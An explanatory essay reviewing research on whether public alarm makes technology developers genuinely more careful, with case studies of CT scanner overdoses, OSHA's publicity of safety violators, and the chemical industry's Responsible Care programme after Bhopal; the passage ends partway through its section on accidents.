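# Does public alarm about a technology make its developers more careful?

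## What public alarm is and how to tell caution from show

Public alarm about a technology is widespread fear or anger about it, visible in news coverage, polls, protests, lawsuits or political demands. Medical scanners, chemical plants, nuclear reactors, genetic engineering, virus research, self-driving cars and social media have all provoked it, and artificial intelligence does now. The technology's developer, meaning the organisation or laboratory that builds or operates it, then has to respond. Economists, sociologists and lawyers have studied whether these responses improve safety, mostly in older industries, and their answers differ.

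Public alarm can give developers more reason to prevent accidents, but it can also make them less willing to admit risks. After a notorious accident, a company that has another one loses more customers, pays larger damages and faces worse political trouble than it would have before, so it has a stronger incentive to prevent one. But an engineer's memo about a hazard, though useful inside the company, can harm it in a newspaper or a courtroom, and managers who expect a hostile reader may prefer that nobody write it.

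### Four responses

Suppose a company's delivery drone falls on a pedestrian and the city is furious. Internal caution is a change in a developer's practices that lowers risk, requires a sacrifice and lasts when nobody outside is watching. For example, the company grounds its drones in strong wind, loses a tenth of its deliveries and keeps the rule after the reporters leave. Performative safety consists of statements, committees, tools or pledges that answer criticism without lowering risk, such as a safety council that meets twice a year and has no power to ground drones. Developer backlash is a hostile or defensive reaction: concealment, lobbying against rules, moving the work elsewhere or ending research that might embarrass the developer. At the drone company, managers might tell engineers to stop recording near misses. Abandonment means stopping a product or line of research because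 of the alarm, as when the company replaces its drones with vans. This ends the risk from drones without making their use more careful, and the public may lose something useful.

Business scholars draw a similar line between "substantive" and "symbolic" responses. *Demand-driven Corporate Social Responsibility* (García Lara, Garcia Osma and colleagues, 2025) studies 12 industrial disasters between 2000 and 2013, nearly all of them explosions. It compares changes in conduct at 426 companies that had not caused a disaster but worked in the same industry as one that had with changes at 2,787 companies in unaffected industries. It measures conduct using ratings of large American companies from KLD, a service that records "concerns", such as toxic emissions, separately from "strengths", such as a published target for cutting carbon. The paper counts a fall in environmental concerns as substantive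 and gains in areas like diversity as symbolic.

Overall ratings in the affected industries rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The gains came from diversity and human rights, while environmental concerns did not detectably fall. When the affected companies were classed individually, 24% were rated substantive, 42% symbolic and 34% neither. Companies in the "neither" group avoided the subject in their annual filings and gave more money to politicians, which looks more like backlash than indifference.

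These shares describe how companies' ratings moved around the time of a disaster, and some of those ratings would have moved anyway. The answer also depends partly on how the changes were coded, since a company that treats its workers better after an oil spill has made a real improvement, but not one that addresses spills. The average result does not depend on the coding, and it is still discouraging, because pressure that began with explosions and spills led mostly to improvements in other areas.

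### How alarm reaches a developer

Public fear reaches a developer through customers, staff, investors, courts, legislators, regulators and industry peers. These groups want different things, and Bams, van der Kroft and Maas (2026) say in *Heterogeneous stakeholder pressure* that research on companies has often ignored those differences.

Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* argues that when users understand a risk, many will accept a product that is safer but slower or otherwise worse, which gives producers a reason to go beyond what regulators require. This incentive fails when buyers cannot judge the risk, and it is weak when the people in danger are bystanders, such as pedestrians under a drone.

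Staff know more than customers and are harder to satisfy with a statement. Whether they report hazards and act on them depends largely on the organisation's shared habits, or safety culture. *Substantive or Symbolic Environmental Strategies* (2017) links pressure from inside a company mainly to substantive environmental commitments and outside pressure mainly to symbolic ones. However, a company whose employees care about a hazard may already have been careful.

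A symbolic response can satisfy investors nearly as well as a substantive one. Funds that choose shares on environmental and social grounds cut their holdings in the companies that García Lara and colleagues classed as neither substantive nor symbolic, but not in the symbolic companies, whose credit ratings also improved. Yet companies that began with more such investors did reduce their environmental concerns, so some shareholders evidently judge companies by more than their publicity.

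Courts make injuries expensive, and the Brookings authors read the limited evidence as showing that liability on average encourages investment in safety. They expect the opposite where damages are exceptionally high or verdicts are hard to predict, as with the jaw-implant maker Vitek. After Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients filed more than 600 lawsuits against DuPont, which had only supplied the polymer. DuPont stopped selling materials for all permanent implants, and in an industry survey about 60% of polymer suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers. Implant patenting fell about 35% below where it would have been had it kept pace with other medical devices. The suppliers had abandoned good and bad implants alike because they could not tell them apart and the market was too small to justify finding out.

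Courts can also reward companies for not studying the harm their products do. A plaintiff has to show that the product caused the harm, which usually takes research that the company is often best placed to do or leave undone. Wagner (2024) argues in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that many corporations have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the science in this way. Two decades earlier, in the *Duke Law Journal*, Wagner called this an "ignorance equilibrium". American evidence law partly protects developers who make their products safer. Under the federal rule reproduced in Justia's *Rule 407*, an injured person cannot use a safety improvement made after the injury as proof of fault. The rule does not cover an improvement made before the injury, even if the company made it after selling the product. A developer who redesigns early, while older units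 are still in use, therefore takes a legal risk that a slower rival avoids.

Legislators and regulators reward compliance with whatever they measure, and they may also reward a promise if it makes a new law look unnecessary. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and asked which ones kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities under heavy surveillance kept them more often, as did those that had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record kept them less often. In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, Short suggests that activists can help by providing "another set of eyeballs". If so, alarm does more good by bringing lasting scrutiny than by bringing a burst of threats.

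Companies have a stake in their competitors' safety, because one company's accident damages the whole industry's reputation. Self-regulation, meaning safety rules that an industry or profession sets and enforces on its own members, can protect careful firms from reckless ones, but it can also shield all of them from criticism. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* describes some schemes as apparently just public relations, meant to quiet the public or keep the government from intervening.

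### Five tests

Five questions help to tell caution from show. Does the developer give something up to adopt the measure? Does the developer follow it when no one is watching? Does someone have the power to stop the work? Do measured harms fall? Does the change last after public attention fades?

Cost is the easiest sign to check. Among the companies that García Lara and colleagues classed as substantive, capital spending rose by about 4.4% relative to revenue and profit margins shrank, while the companies classed as symbolic showed no such rise. But spending can also be for show. García Lara and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues in which oil companies that gave more to charity went on to have more oil spills. To count as caution, the sacrifice has to affect the dangerous activity itself, through delay, lost sales or a worse product.

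Conduct that nobody observes is hard to study, but *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) did so with satellite data. Many American air-quality monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance, while satellites pass over every day. The satellite data showed 1.6% less particulate pollution on the monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% where a county had recently come close to the legal limit, nearly vanished after a spell of clean air, and did not appear around monitors that ran daily. The pressure came from regulation and fell largely on local governments, so these percentages can't be applied to technology companies facing public alarm. But those companies, too, are probably most likely to put on a show for observers when a bad result would hurt them most.

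The power to stop the work matters because developers are most tempted to ignore safety advice when following it would be most expensive. Even an honest, expert adviser may lose every argument the week before a launch. The evidence for this is indirect. García Lara and colleagues found that companies with stronger corporate governance before a disaster reduced their environmental problems afterwards, while those with weaker governance only added strengths in other areas. A committee that began as show is still worth reassessing after some years, because it can become more effective. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change* says that the social-responsibility committees and reports companies introduce in response to activists usually become permanent and create internal champions for the cause.

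Measured harm is the most direct evidence if the harm is common enough to count. Counting rare catastrophes provides almost no information. A plant with a 1% chance of disaster each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99^10). A plant with half that yearly risk has about a 95% chance. Ten years without a disaster therefore cannot distinguish the two plants. The evidence has to come from near misses, equipment failures and other precursors, but a defensive developer stops collecting that information.

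The evidence suggests that extra caution fades with time. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that a serious error pulls an organisation towards safety and away from innovation or efficiency, but that this pull weakens. They tested this on drug companies. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 companies had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. These companies then filed fewer patents and tested their drugs more, but the extra caution later declined. Over time, staff leave, new executives arrive, investors grow restless, and a long run without errors starts to look like proof that the danger has gone.

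### The problem of cause

Even a real improvement may not be caused by alarm. Alarm usually follows an accident and comes with regulation. Engineers learn from the accident itself, and the regulation forces changes whether or not anyone is still afraid. Technology also tends to get safer as it matures, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute all of the improvement to alarm.

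The difference-in-differences method estimates an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. In an invented example, two regions, the Valley and the Coast, have paint factories. A fire in the Valley causes an outcry there, but hardly anyone on the Coast hears of it.

| Injuries per 1,000 workers | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
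| Other Valley factories | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Coast factories | 18 | 15 | −3 |

Injuries in the Valley fell by 8, but they also fell by 3 on the Coast, where there had been no fire. The estimated effect is −8 − (−3) = −5. This assumes that injuries in the Valley would also have fallen by 3 without the fire. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption, and they check it by looking at whether the groups moved together in earlier years. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else that happened only in the Valley. If the Valley's government doubled its inspections after the fire, the −5 combines the effects of the outcry and the inspections.

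*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) comes closer than most studies to separating caution from show. It examines the five American coal-mine disasters between 2000 and 2014 that killed at least five people each, and tracks other mines in the same state, where web searches about mining accidents had jumped. In the second year after a disaster, those mines had 18% fewer less-severe accidents than average, and their output per worker-hour was 11% lower. Deaths were 80% lower, though the researchers urge caution about that figure because deaths had already dipped in some quarters before the disasters. The number of coal-mining managers in the state rose by more than 40%. Federal inspections at the other mines did not increase, so stricter enforcement does not explain the change.

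After ordinary fatal accidents, inspectors came more often to the mine where the death occurred. Minor accidents there fell by 14%, but severe accidents and productivity did not change significantly.

That is good evidence that something other than inspection made mines more careful, but it does not prove that public anger did. A disaster nearby may have convinced managers and miners that their own mine was more dangerous than they had thought, a possibility the paper acknowledges. The gain in safety also did not last, as the paper found no long-run effect on accidents. A comparison between states also misses any effect that a disaster had on the whole country. If only a few companies build a technology and people everywhere fear it, there may be no unaffected group to compare them with.

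Famous cases also bias the evidence. García Lara and colleagues used Google searches to separate disasters that drew much attention from those that drew little. Environmental concerns fell in industries hit by the much-searched disasters and rose in the others, though the statistical evidence for the rise is weaker. Anyone who learns about alarm from Deepwater Horizon will therefore tend to overestimate the effect of an average accident. Concealment distorts the record less predictably, because historians can study only the cases where it failed.

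### The technopanic objection

Some writers doubt that alarm deserves encouragement. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially when the young use it. What drives such panics is "threat inflation", a term from foreign-policy studies for elites' attempts to stir up more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. Researchers get grants for finding problems, the press prefers their worst results, politicians want to be seen acting, and each group's alarm confirms the others'. The cycle tends to end in calls for legislation. Thierer's examples include the Deleting Online Predators Act of 2006, a bill to ban social networking sites from schools and libraries, which won 410 votes in the US House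 of Representatives but died in the Senate.

Thierer's deeper worry is the precautionary principle, under which nobody may use an innovation until its developer proves it harmless. He prefers to educate people, experiment, and adapt as problems appear. He also thinks panic distracts from more serious dangers and leads people to ignore the next warning.

Thierer's argument is strongest for the subjects he writes about, the internet and the media, where society can usually correct a mistake after making it. It weakens as the possible harm becomes harder to reverse, because people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. It is also mainly about law, and a panic that leads to a foolish statute could still make a company more careful.

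But the evidence from coal mines gives Thierer some support even there. Gowrisankaran and colleagues put a money value on the injuries and deaths that the extra caution prevented, and estimated that the lost productivity cost about two and a half times as much. The caution was real by most of the five tests, but on those figures it cost more than it was worth. The calculation would change with a different value for a miner's life or a danger larger than the one the mines faced.

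## CT scanner overdoses and named workplace violators: two measured effects of publicity

Economists have measured the effects of publicity through two of these groups, customers and staff. One study follows makers of medical scanners after a press scandal about radiation overdoses, and the other follows American workplaces after the government publicly named a nearby workplace for breaking safety rules. Both found improvements, but the scanner study measured inventions and new products, while the workplace study measured hazards and injuries.

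### The overdoses at Cedars-Sinai

A CT (computed tomography) scanner takes X-rays from many angles and combines them into detailed cross-sections of the body. This detail requires a higher dose of radiation. A chest CT scan delivers about 350 times as much radiation as an ordinary chest X-ray.

Around 2008, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles changed the settings on a CT scanner so that doctors could see blood flow in the brain more clearly. The new settings gave 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA CT overdose probe focuses on Cedars-Sinai*, the hospital learned of the problem only in August 2009, when a patient complained of patchy hair loss. FDA's *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2010) warns that excess radiation can go unnoticed if the dose is too low to cause hair loss or reddened skin, but can still raise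 the risk of cancer.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, alerted hospitals to the overdoses on 8 October 2009. A week later the *New York Times* reported them, along with the case of a two-year-old boy in northern California whose scan at a hospital lasted 68 minutes instead of the usual few. The newspaper then published more than 20 articles about medical radiation over two years. By October 2010 the FDA knew of about 385 overdosed patients at six hospitals.

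GE and Toshiba had made the scanners. The FDA found that neither company had broken any rules and that the machines did not overdose patients when hospitals followed the manufacturers' specifications. The hospital itself had made the error at Cedars-Sinai. A bill with 134 co-sponsors from both parties would have required operators of such machines to be certified, but Congress never enacted it.

Patients and doctors did become more worried. In a 2002 survey, 3% of patients and 9% of emergency doctors believed that CT scans raise the lifetime risk of cancer. In a 2010 survey, 25% of patients believed this, and in a 2012 survey, nearly all the doctors knew of a possible cancer risk from a CT scan of the head. These were different surveys of different people, so the comparison is rough, but the change is large.

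### What the scanner makers did

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, asked whether this fear changed what companies invented. The American patent office sorts patents for radiation-based diagnostic devices into 140 subclasses, eight of which concern safety measures such as shielding, exposure control and fault detection. Galasso and Luo used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare these eight with the other 132 from 2005 to 2015.

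From 2010 on, the safety subclasses averaged about 3.41 patents a year each, compared with the 1.63 expected if they had only kept pace with the other subclasses. The difference of 1.78 is an increase of about 110%. If the scandal had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time (p = 0.029). The absolute increase is small, at about 14 extra patents a year for the whole industry across the eight safety subclasses.

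The comparison may exaggerate the effect. The owners of 87% of the safety patents also patented other features of the same devices. If they moved engineers from those features to safety, the comparison group would shrink while the safety group grew, and the estimate would count the same move twice. Galasso and Luo repeated the analysis with more distant technologies. Safety patents rose by 56% to 87% relative to patents for ultrasound and other radiation-free diagnostic devices, or for medical implants. The strictest test removed every owner that had patents in both radiation safety and implants, which excluded more than half of the safety patents. The rise was then 36%, with weaker statistical support (p = 0.073). Safety patents rose in all these tests, but the size of the increase could be anything from a third to a doubling.

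Manufacturers also introduced more new products. They must notify the FDA before they sell a new scanner, and these filings rose by about 30% for radiation-based diagnostic devices relative to other devices (p = 0.07). Nearly all of the rise came from filings whose safety summaries mentioned "dose". A company can mention dose just to reassure buyers, so the mentions alone don't show that the new machines worked differently.

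Some of the changes were easy and needed little research. Manufacturers added dose displays, warnings when a planned dose exceeded a preset level, software that recorded doses, and revised instructions for particular scans. The chief executive of Cedars-Sinai had asked the FDA for such features right after the scandal. The FDA recommended them, and the industry's trade association wrote them into a series of standards from October 2010.

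The other change was in how a scanner turns X-ray measurements into a picture. For more than 30 years the industry had used filtered back projection, which is fast but needs a high dose to produce a sharp image. The alternative, iterative reconstruction, starts with a guess at the picture and repeatedly corrects it, and can cut the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known of it since the 1970s, but manufacturers had shelved it because it took about 45 minutes per slice, compared with 30 seconds for the standard method. Even on modern computers it was slower, and its images looked so unnaturally smooth that, by one estimate, radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to them. Among CT filings after 2010, 38 of the 66 that offered iterative reconstruction mentioned a dose reduction, compared with none of the other 118.

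The redesign is better evidence of caution than the warnings and displays, because it made scanners worse at what doctors had paid for. An industry insider told Galasso and Luo that before the scandal, doctors had mainly wanted to "see more stuff".

Companies not involved in the accidents also responded. GE and Siemens offered iterative reconstruction in 2010, Toshiba and Philips in 2011, and Hitachi, the smallest of the five leading makers, in 2015. The published version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* reports that large and small firms increased their patenting to a similar degree, but that the large firms launched more new products and did more of the radical redesign. The large firms had the research budgets and sales networks to do so.

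The early dates also suggest that the first products relied on techniques invented before the scandal. Galasso and Luo infer this because a company can hardly invent, test and sell a new imaging method within a year or so. Safety patents rose more slowly, and the yearly difference became statistically clear only in 2013. Fear seems to have first given manufacturers a reason to sell technology they already had, and later to invent more.

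### When fear helps innovation

Customers' fear reduced the use of scanners but increased purchases of new ones. Among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, high-radiation scans fell by about 20% relative to other kinds of imaging. Insurance payments for these scans had not fallen relative to the others, so doctors had no new financial reason to avoid them. Hospitals and clinics wanted safer scanners, and became about 25% more likely to replace or substantially upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine.

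Galasso and Luo built a model to work out when such fear increases innovation overall. Each possible product has a level of quality, such as image sharpness, and a level of risk. When buyers become more afraid, they pay more for safety. Some excellent but risky products are then no longer worth developing, while some safer but less impressive ones become profitable. Research therefore shifts towards safety, but the total amount can rise or fall. If products much safer than those on sale are scientifically possible, the new safety work outweighs the abandoned projects. If existing products are already about as safe as anyone can make them, fear mostly leads firms to abandon projects.

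CT scanners could be improved a great deal because a method that could remove most of the radiation was not being used. The polymer suppliers that left the medical implant market after Vitek's bankruptcy seem to have had no comparable fix.

The scanner study did not measure how much radiation patients received, which is the most important measurement. A low-dose scanner protects patients only if the hospital uses the low-dose setting. The new warnings also left the choice of dose to the operator. FDA told hospitals not to treat an alert level as a limit, because there could be good reasons to exceed it. The fall in scanning must have spared some people radiation, but some of the scans doctors stopped ordering may have been useful.

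Regulators are another possible cause. In a 2020 appendix, Galasso and Luo show that from late 2009 the FDA's approval times for radiation-based devices rose relative to those for other devices, which suggests closer scrutiny. They argue that regulation cannot explain the redesign, because the FDA and the industry standards asked only for the easy fixes. This argument is persuasive for iterative reconstruction but much less so for the alerts and displays. A manufacturer facing a slower and more suspicious regulator might also add safety features that nobody had required. CT use did not fall relative to magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) in other rich countries, but this cannot separate the effect of publicity from that of regulation, because the press campaign and the FDA's scrutiny were both American.

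The change lasted. Filings that mentioned dose were still increasing several years after the scandal, and high-radiation scanning had not recovered by 2017. But it is hard to say how much the manufacturers gave up. They accepted slower machines and stranger images, yet they also sold more upgrades, and the largest companies' share of the American market grew between 2011 and 2013. Their customers paid for much of the caution, and could judge what they were buying because a scanner can display its dose and hospitals can compare the numbers.

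### Naming violators

The best evidence on staff comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, which inspects fewer than 1% of the workplaces it covers each year. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. About 1% of inspections reached that level. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who became head of the agency soon afterwards, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

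Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the threshold to isolate the effect of publicity, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably about as dangerous as one with a $39,000 fine, but it is much more likely to appear in the newspaper. If the first workplace's neighbours then become safer than the second's, publicity is the most likely reason. The design would fail if employers could negotiate their fines down to just below the threshold, but OSHA had not announced the threshold, and in an earlier draft Johnson (2017) found no unusual cluster of fines beneath it. The design also avoids a weakness of the coal-mine research, in which a deadly accident and the outcry over it happened together.

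Johnson looked at other workplaces in the same sector during the three years after the fine. OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly, so among workplaces within 5 kilometres, crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at the neighbours of workplaces just above the threshold than at the neighbours of those just below it. Because crossing the threshold led to an additional release only about a quarter of the time, the effect of one release is 0.40 / 0.24, or about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, compared with an average of 2.3 without a release. The figures in Johnson's appendix show a smaller effect when the comparison covers a wider area.

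| Other workplaces in the same sector | Average violations per inspection | Effect of one press release | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 2.3 | −1.68 | −73% |
| Within 10 km | 2.3 | −0.84 | −37% |
| Within 25 km | 2.2 | −0.81 | −37% |
| Within 50 km | 2.2 | −0.66 | −30% |

The 73% estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations. But the effect at 50 kilometres, which is based on far more inspections, is also clearly different from zero. The violations that inspectors rated most hazardous fell as well, and Johnson found fewer injuries, so employers did more than fix trivial faults. The improvement showed no sign of fading over the three years. In regions that had no publicity policy before 2009, a fine above $40,000 made no difference to neighbouring workplaces, so the size of the fine alone does not explain the result.

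Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to reduce violations as much as one press release does. Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* explains the calculation. In the three years after a release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 kilometres. The release reduces violations at those workplaces by 30%, while an earlier study found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. These rounded figures give 311 × 30 / 48, or about 194, close to the published 210. The calculation leaves out any deterrent effect that inspections may have on nearby workplaces. OSHA also could not replace inspections with press releases, since every release depends on an inspection that found something serious.

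### Why employers reacted

Johnson concludes that employers wanted to avoid "costly responses from workers", who might quit, demand higher pay or press for safer conditions. The main evidence is that the effect depended on unions. Within 10 kilometres, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection in counties where unions were strong and had no effect where they were weak. The pattern was similar when comparing states without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions, to states with them. Heavily unionised places also differ in their industries and politics, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. The estimates for injuries point the same way but are too imprecise to add much.

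Managers may instead have learned from the releases what inspectors were looking for. If so, they would have fixed the kinds of violation in the news and ignored the rest. Johnson found that publicised and other violations each fell by 0.22 per inspection at the threshold. This is evidence against the explanation, but it doesn't rule it out, because the publicised kinds were less common to begin with and so fell by a larger proportion.

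At least one customer reacted to the publicity. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier a week after OSHA publicised the supplier's violations. Company lawyers also told Michaels that their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

In *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) examined one action workers can take, reporting their employer, using 554 press releases from 2003 to 2023. After a release, tips to OSHA about workplaces in the same industry and county rose by about 15%. The increase was concentrated in states with strong unions and after releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme. Tips did not rise significantly when the news media ignored the release. The additional tips led to more inspections, and injury rates fell over the next two years, so part of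 the benefit of publicity comes through ordinary enforcement.

There were few extra tips, however. Tips averaged 0.79 a month before a release, so a 15% rise over six months is about 0.7 of a tip per release (0.79 × 6 × 0.15). The increase also disappeared after about six months, while the improvement in compliance that Johnson found lasted at least three years. If employers were reacting to their workers, it was probably more to what workers might do than to actual complaints.

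Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, doubts that a press release can have such a wide effect and told Safety+Health that too many other things influence safety. The comparison around the threshold answers much of that objection. His other complaint is harder to dismiss. Because the size of the fine triggers the press release, a company with a hundred minor violations and a small fine never gets one, although it may be the more dangerous employer. The publicity also depends on who runs the agency. The first Trump administration ended the policy, and in Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson said releases fell from a few dozen a month to four or five. By the summer of 2026, OSHA was again naming companies and their fines in its *News Releases*.

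A press release is also much more specific than public alarm. In April 2009, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, and the local newspaper reported it the same day. The story listed the faults, including missing guardrails and flexible cords used in place of fixed wiring. Any other plant manager in town could read it and know what to check. People who fear a technology in general can rarely give its developers such a list.

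## Chemical plants after Bhopal

The American chemical industry faced this more general kind of fear in the 1980s and wrote its own list of what to fix. On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas used to make pesticides, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The leak was the deadliest industrial accident on record, and estimates of the dead range from about 3,000 to 20,000.

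Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, while the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report these polls and add that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Some of the decline may have come before Bhopal, but executives saw the disaster as a problem for the whole industry. "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue," said Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson.

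In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Robert Kennedy, a later head of Union Carbide, said that Bhopal, "more than anything else", led the industry to adopt it. Alarm helped to produce the programme, but we can't conclude from this that the programme made anyone more careful.

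Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of chemicals, and relations with neighbours. Each year a member company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The codes specified what a company should organise but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but gave no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper.

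The association did not require outside certification before 2002, and in the programme's first decade it expelled nobody for failing to follow the codes. Antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another, and unlike the nuclear industry's peer-inspection body, the association had no regulator ready to act on a bad report. It relied instead on embarrassment, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". At regional meetings, the heads of leading companies pressed the laggards to do better.

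In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, called 192 members' facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The group repeated the exercise in 1998, after the association had introduced reviews by industry peers, and found only a quarter of facilities willing and able to share the information. The calls tested openness rather than safety, though openness was probably the easiest of the programme's promises to keep.

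### Free riding on a shared reputation

When the public judges an industry as a whole, one company's care also protects its competitors. Suppose ten chemical companies share a reputation, and a $3 million safety project at one of them would save each of the ten $1 million in lost sales and new regulation. The industry would gain a net $7 million, but the company that paid for the project would lose $2 million, so each company would prefer that another do it. Economists call this free riding. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already described such collective-action problems in Responsible Care five years after it began.

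*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured how much chemical companies shared a reputation. It examined 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and tracked the share prices of other companies with chemical operations over the five days after each one. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, when alarm was at its height, it cost them about 1.1%, roughly what the company that had the accident lost on average over the whole period (about 1%). After Responsible Care began, accidents cost the other companies almost nothing.

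Non-members benefited from the relief after 1989 as much as members did, and a company could also join and do very little. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, calls such members "laggards" and says they tended to be dirtier companies in dirtier parts of the industry. Membership gave them some legal protection, because a company that follows its industry's accepted practices is harder to call negligent in court. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members also received fewer planned inspections, and possibly more lenient ones, though their overall chance of an inspection was no lower.

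Unlike a fishing village, which can save its shared fishery only by catching fewer fish, a trade association can restore its members' shared reputation by changing what people think. The chemical association spent millions on advertising, and its members gave thousands of plant tours. Barnett and King found that the relief came from milder investor reactions to accidents at member companies, and they suggest that better communication was the reason. Investors may therefore have reacted less strongly even if the plants were no safer.

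### Pollution

King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories have reported their toxic emissions since 1987. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared the emissions of each of 3,606 facilities with the level they would expect from its size and line of business. Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and then improved more slowly than non-members.

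That last finding lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, although so few companies joined or left during the period that this test had little data to draw on. They could say with more confidence that members had not improved faster.

Both members and non-members of Responsible Care became cleaner. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. The decline sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards the companies outside it. None of the research on Responsible Care can isolate the effect of public alarm by comparing members with non-members, because both groups lived through the same alarm.

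A more basic difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those that found it hardest to cut pollution were also the keenest on good publicity, members would compare badly with other companies even if the programme helped them. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that did not directly affect the plant they were studying, which economists call instrumental variables. For example, if local regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana, where the New Jersey regulators have no power. If pollution from the Louisiana plant then changes, membership is a plausible cause.

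An early version of the study found no clear effect of programme membership on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from 2% lower to 12% higher. The version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of reductions.

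The gap between the two versions is a reason not to rely on the exact figure. The method could also make membership look worse than it was if Dow responded to New Jersey by moving its dirtiest production to Louisiana. Factories also report their own emissions, and King and Lenox note that members may simply have reported more carefully. But neither team found that joining reduced pollution.

### Accidents

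After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a national commission recommended that offshore drillers copy Responsible Care. Nobody had yet tested whether the program prevented accidents. The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, then tested this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They followed 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital.

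In an average year, 1.59% of members' plants had such an accident, compared with 1.12% of other plants. This gap doesn't show that the programme was harmful, because members tended to own bigger plants in more polluting lines of business. The programme's effect is the difference between the members' accident rate and what that rate would have been without the programme.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated this with another instrumental variable, the share of a company's emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants. The government was already forcing companies to install new controls on these chemicals, so companies that emitted mostly these had little extra to do to meet the programme's pollution code, and they joined more often. The required equipment burns or absorbs gases before they leave the plant, but it doesn't stop a pressure vessel from exploding or a worker from falling. If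 companies with this reason to join also had fewer accidents, after allowing for plant size, inspections, unions and other differences, the programme was probably the cause.

On this estimate, members' yearly accident risk would have been 4.31% without the programme and was 1.32% with it, a fall of 69%. The published version gives the same reduction, 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants. It also reports a simpler method, which matches members' plants with similar-looking plants outside the programme and does not adjust for hidden differences. This method gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which, added to the observed rate of 1.59%, implies a risk of about 2.25% without the programme.

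| Comparison | Yearly risk without the programme | Yearly risk with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rates (non-members and members) | 1.12% | 1.59% | +42% |
| Matching similar plants | about 2.25% | 1.59% | about −29% |
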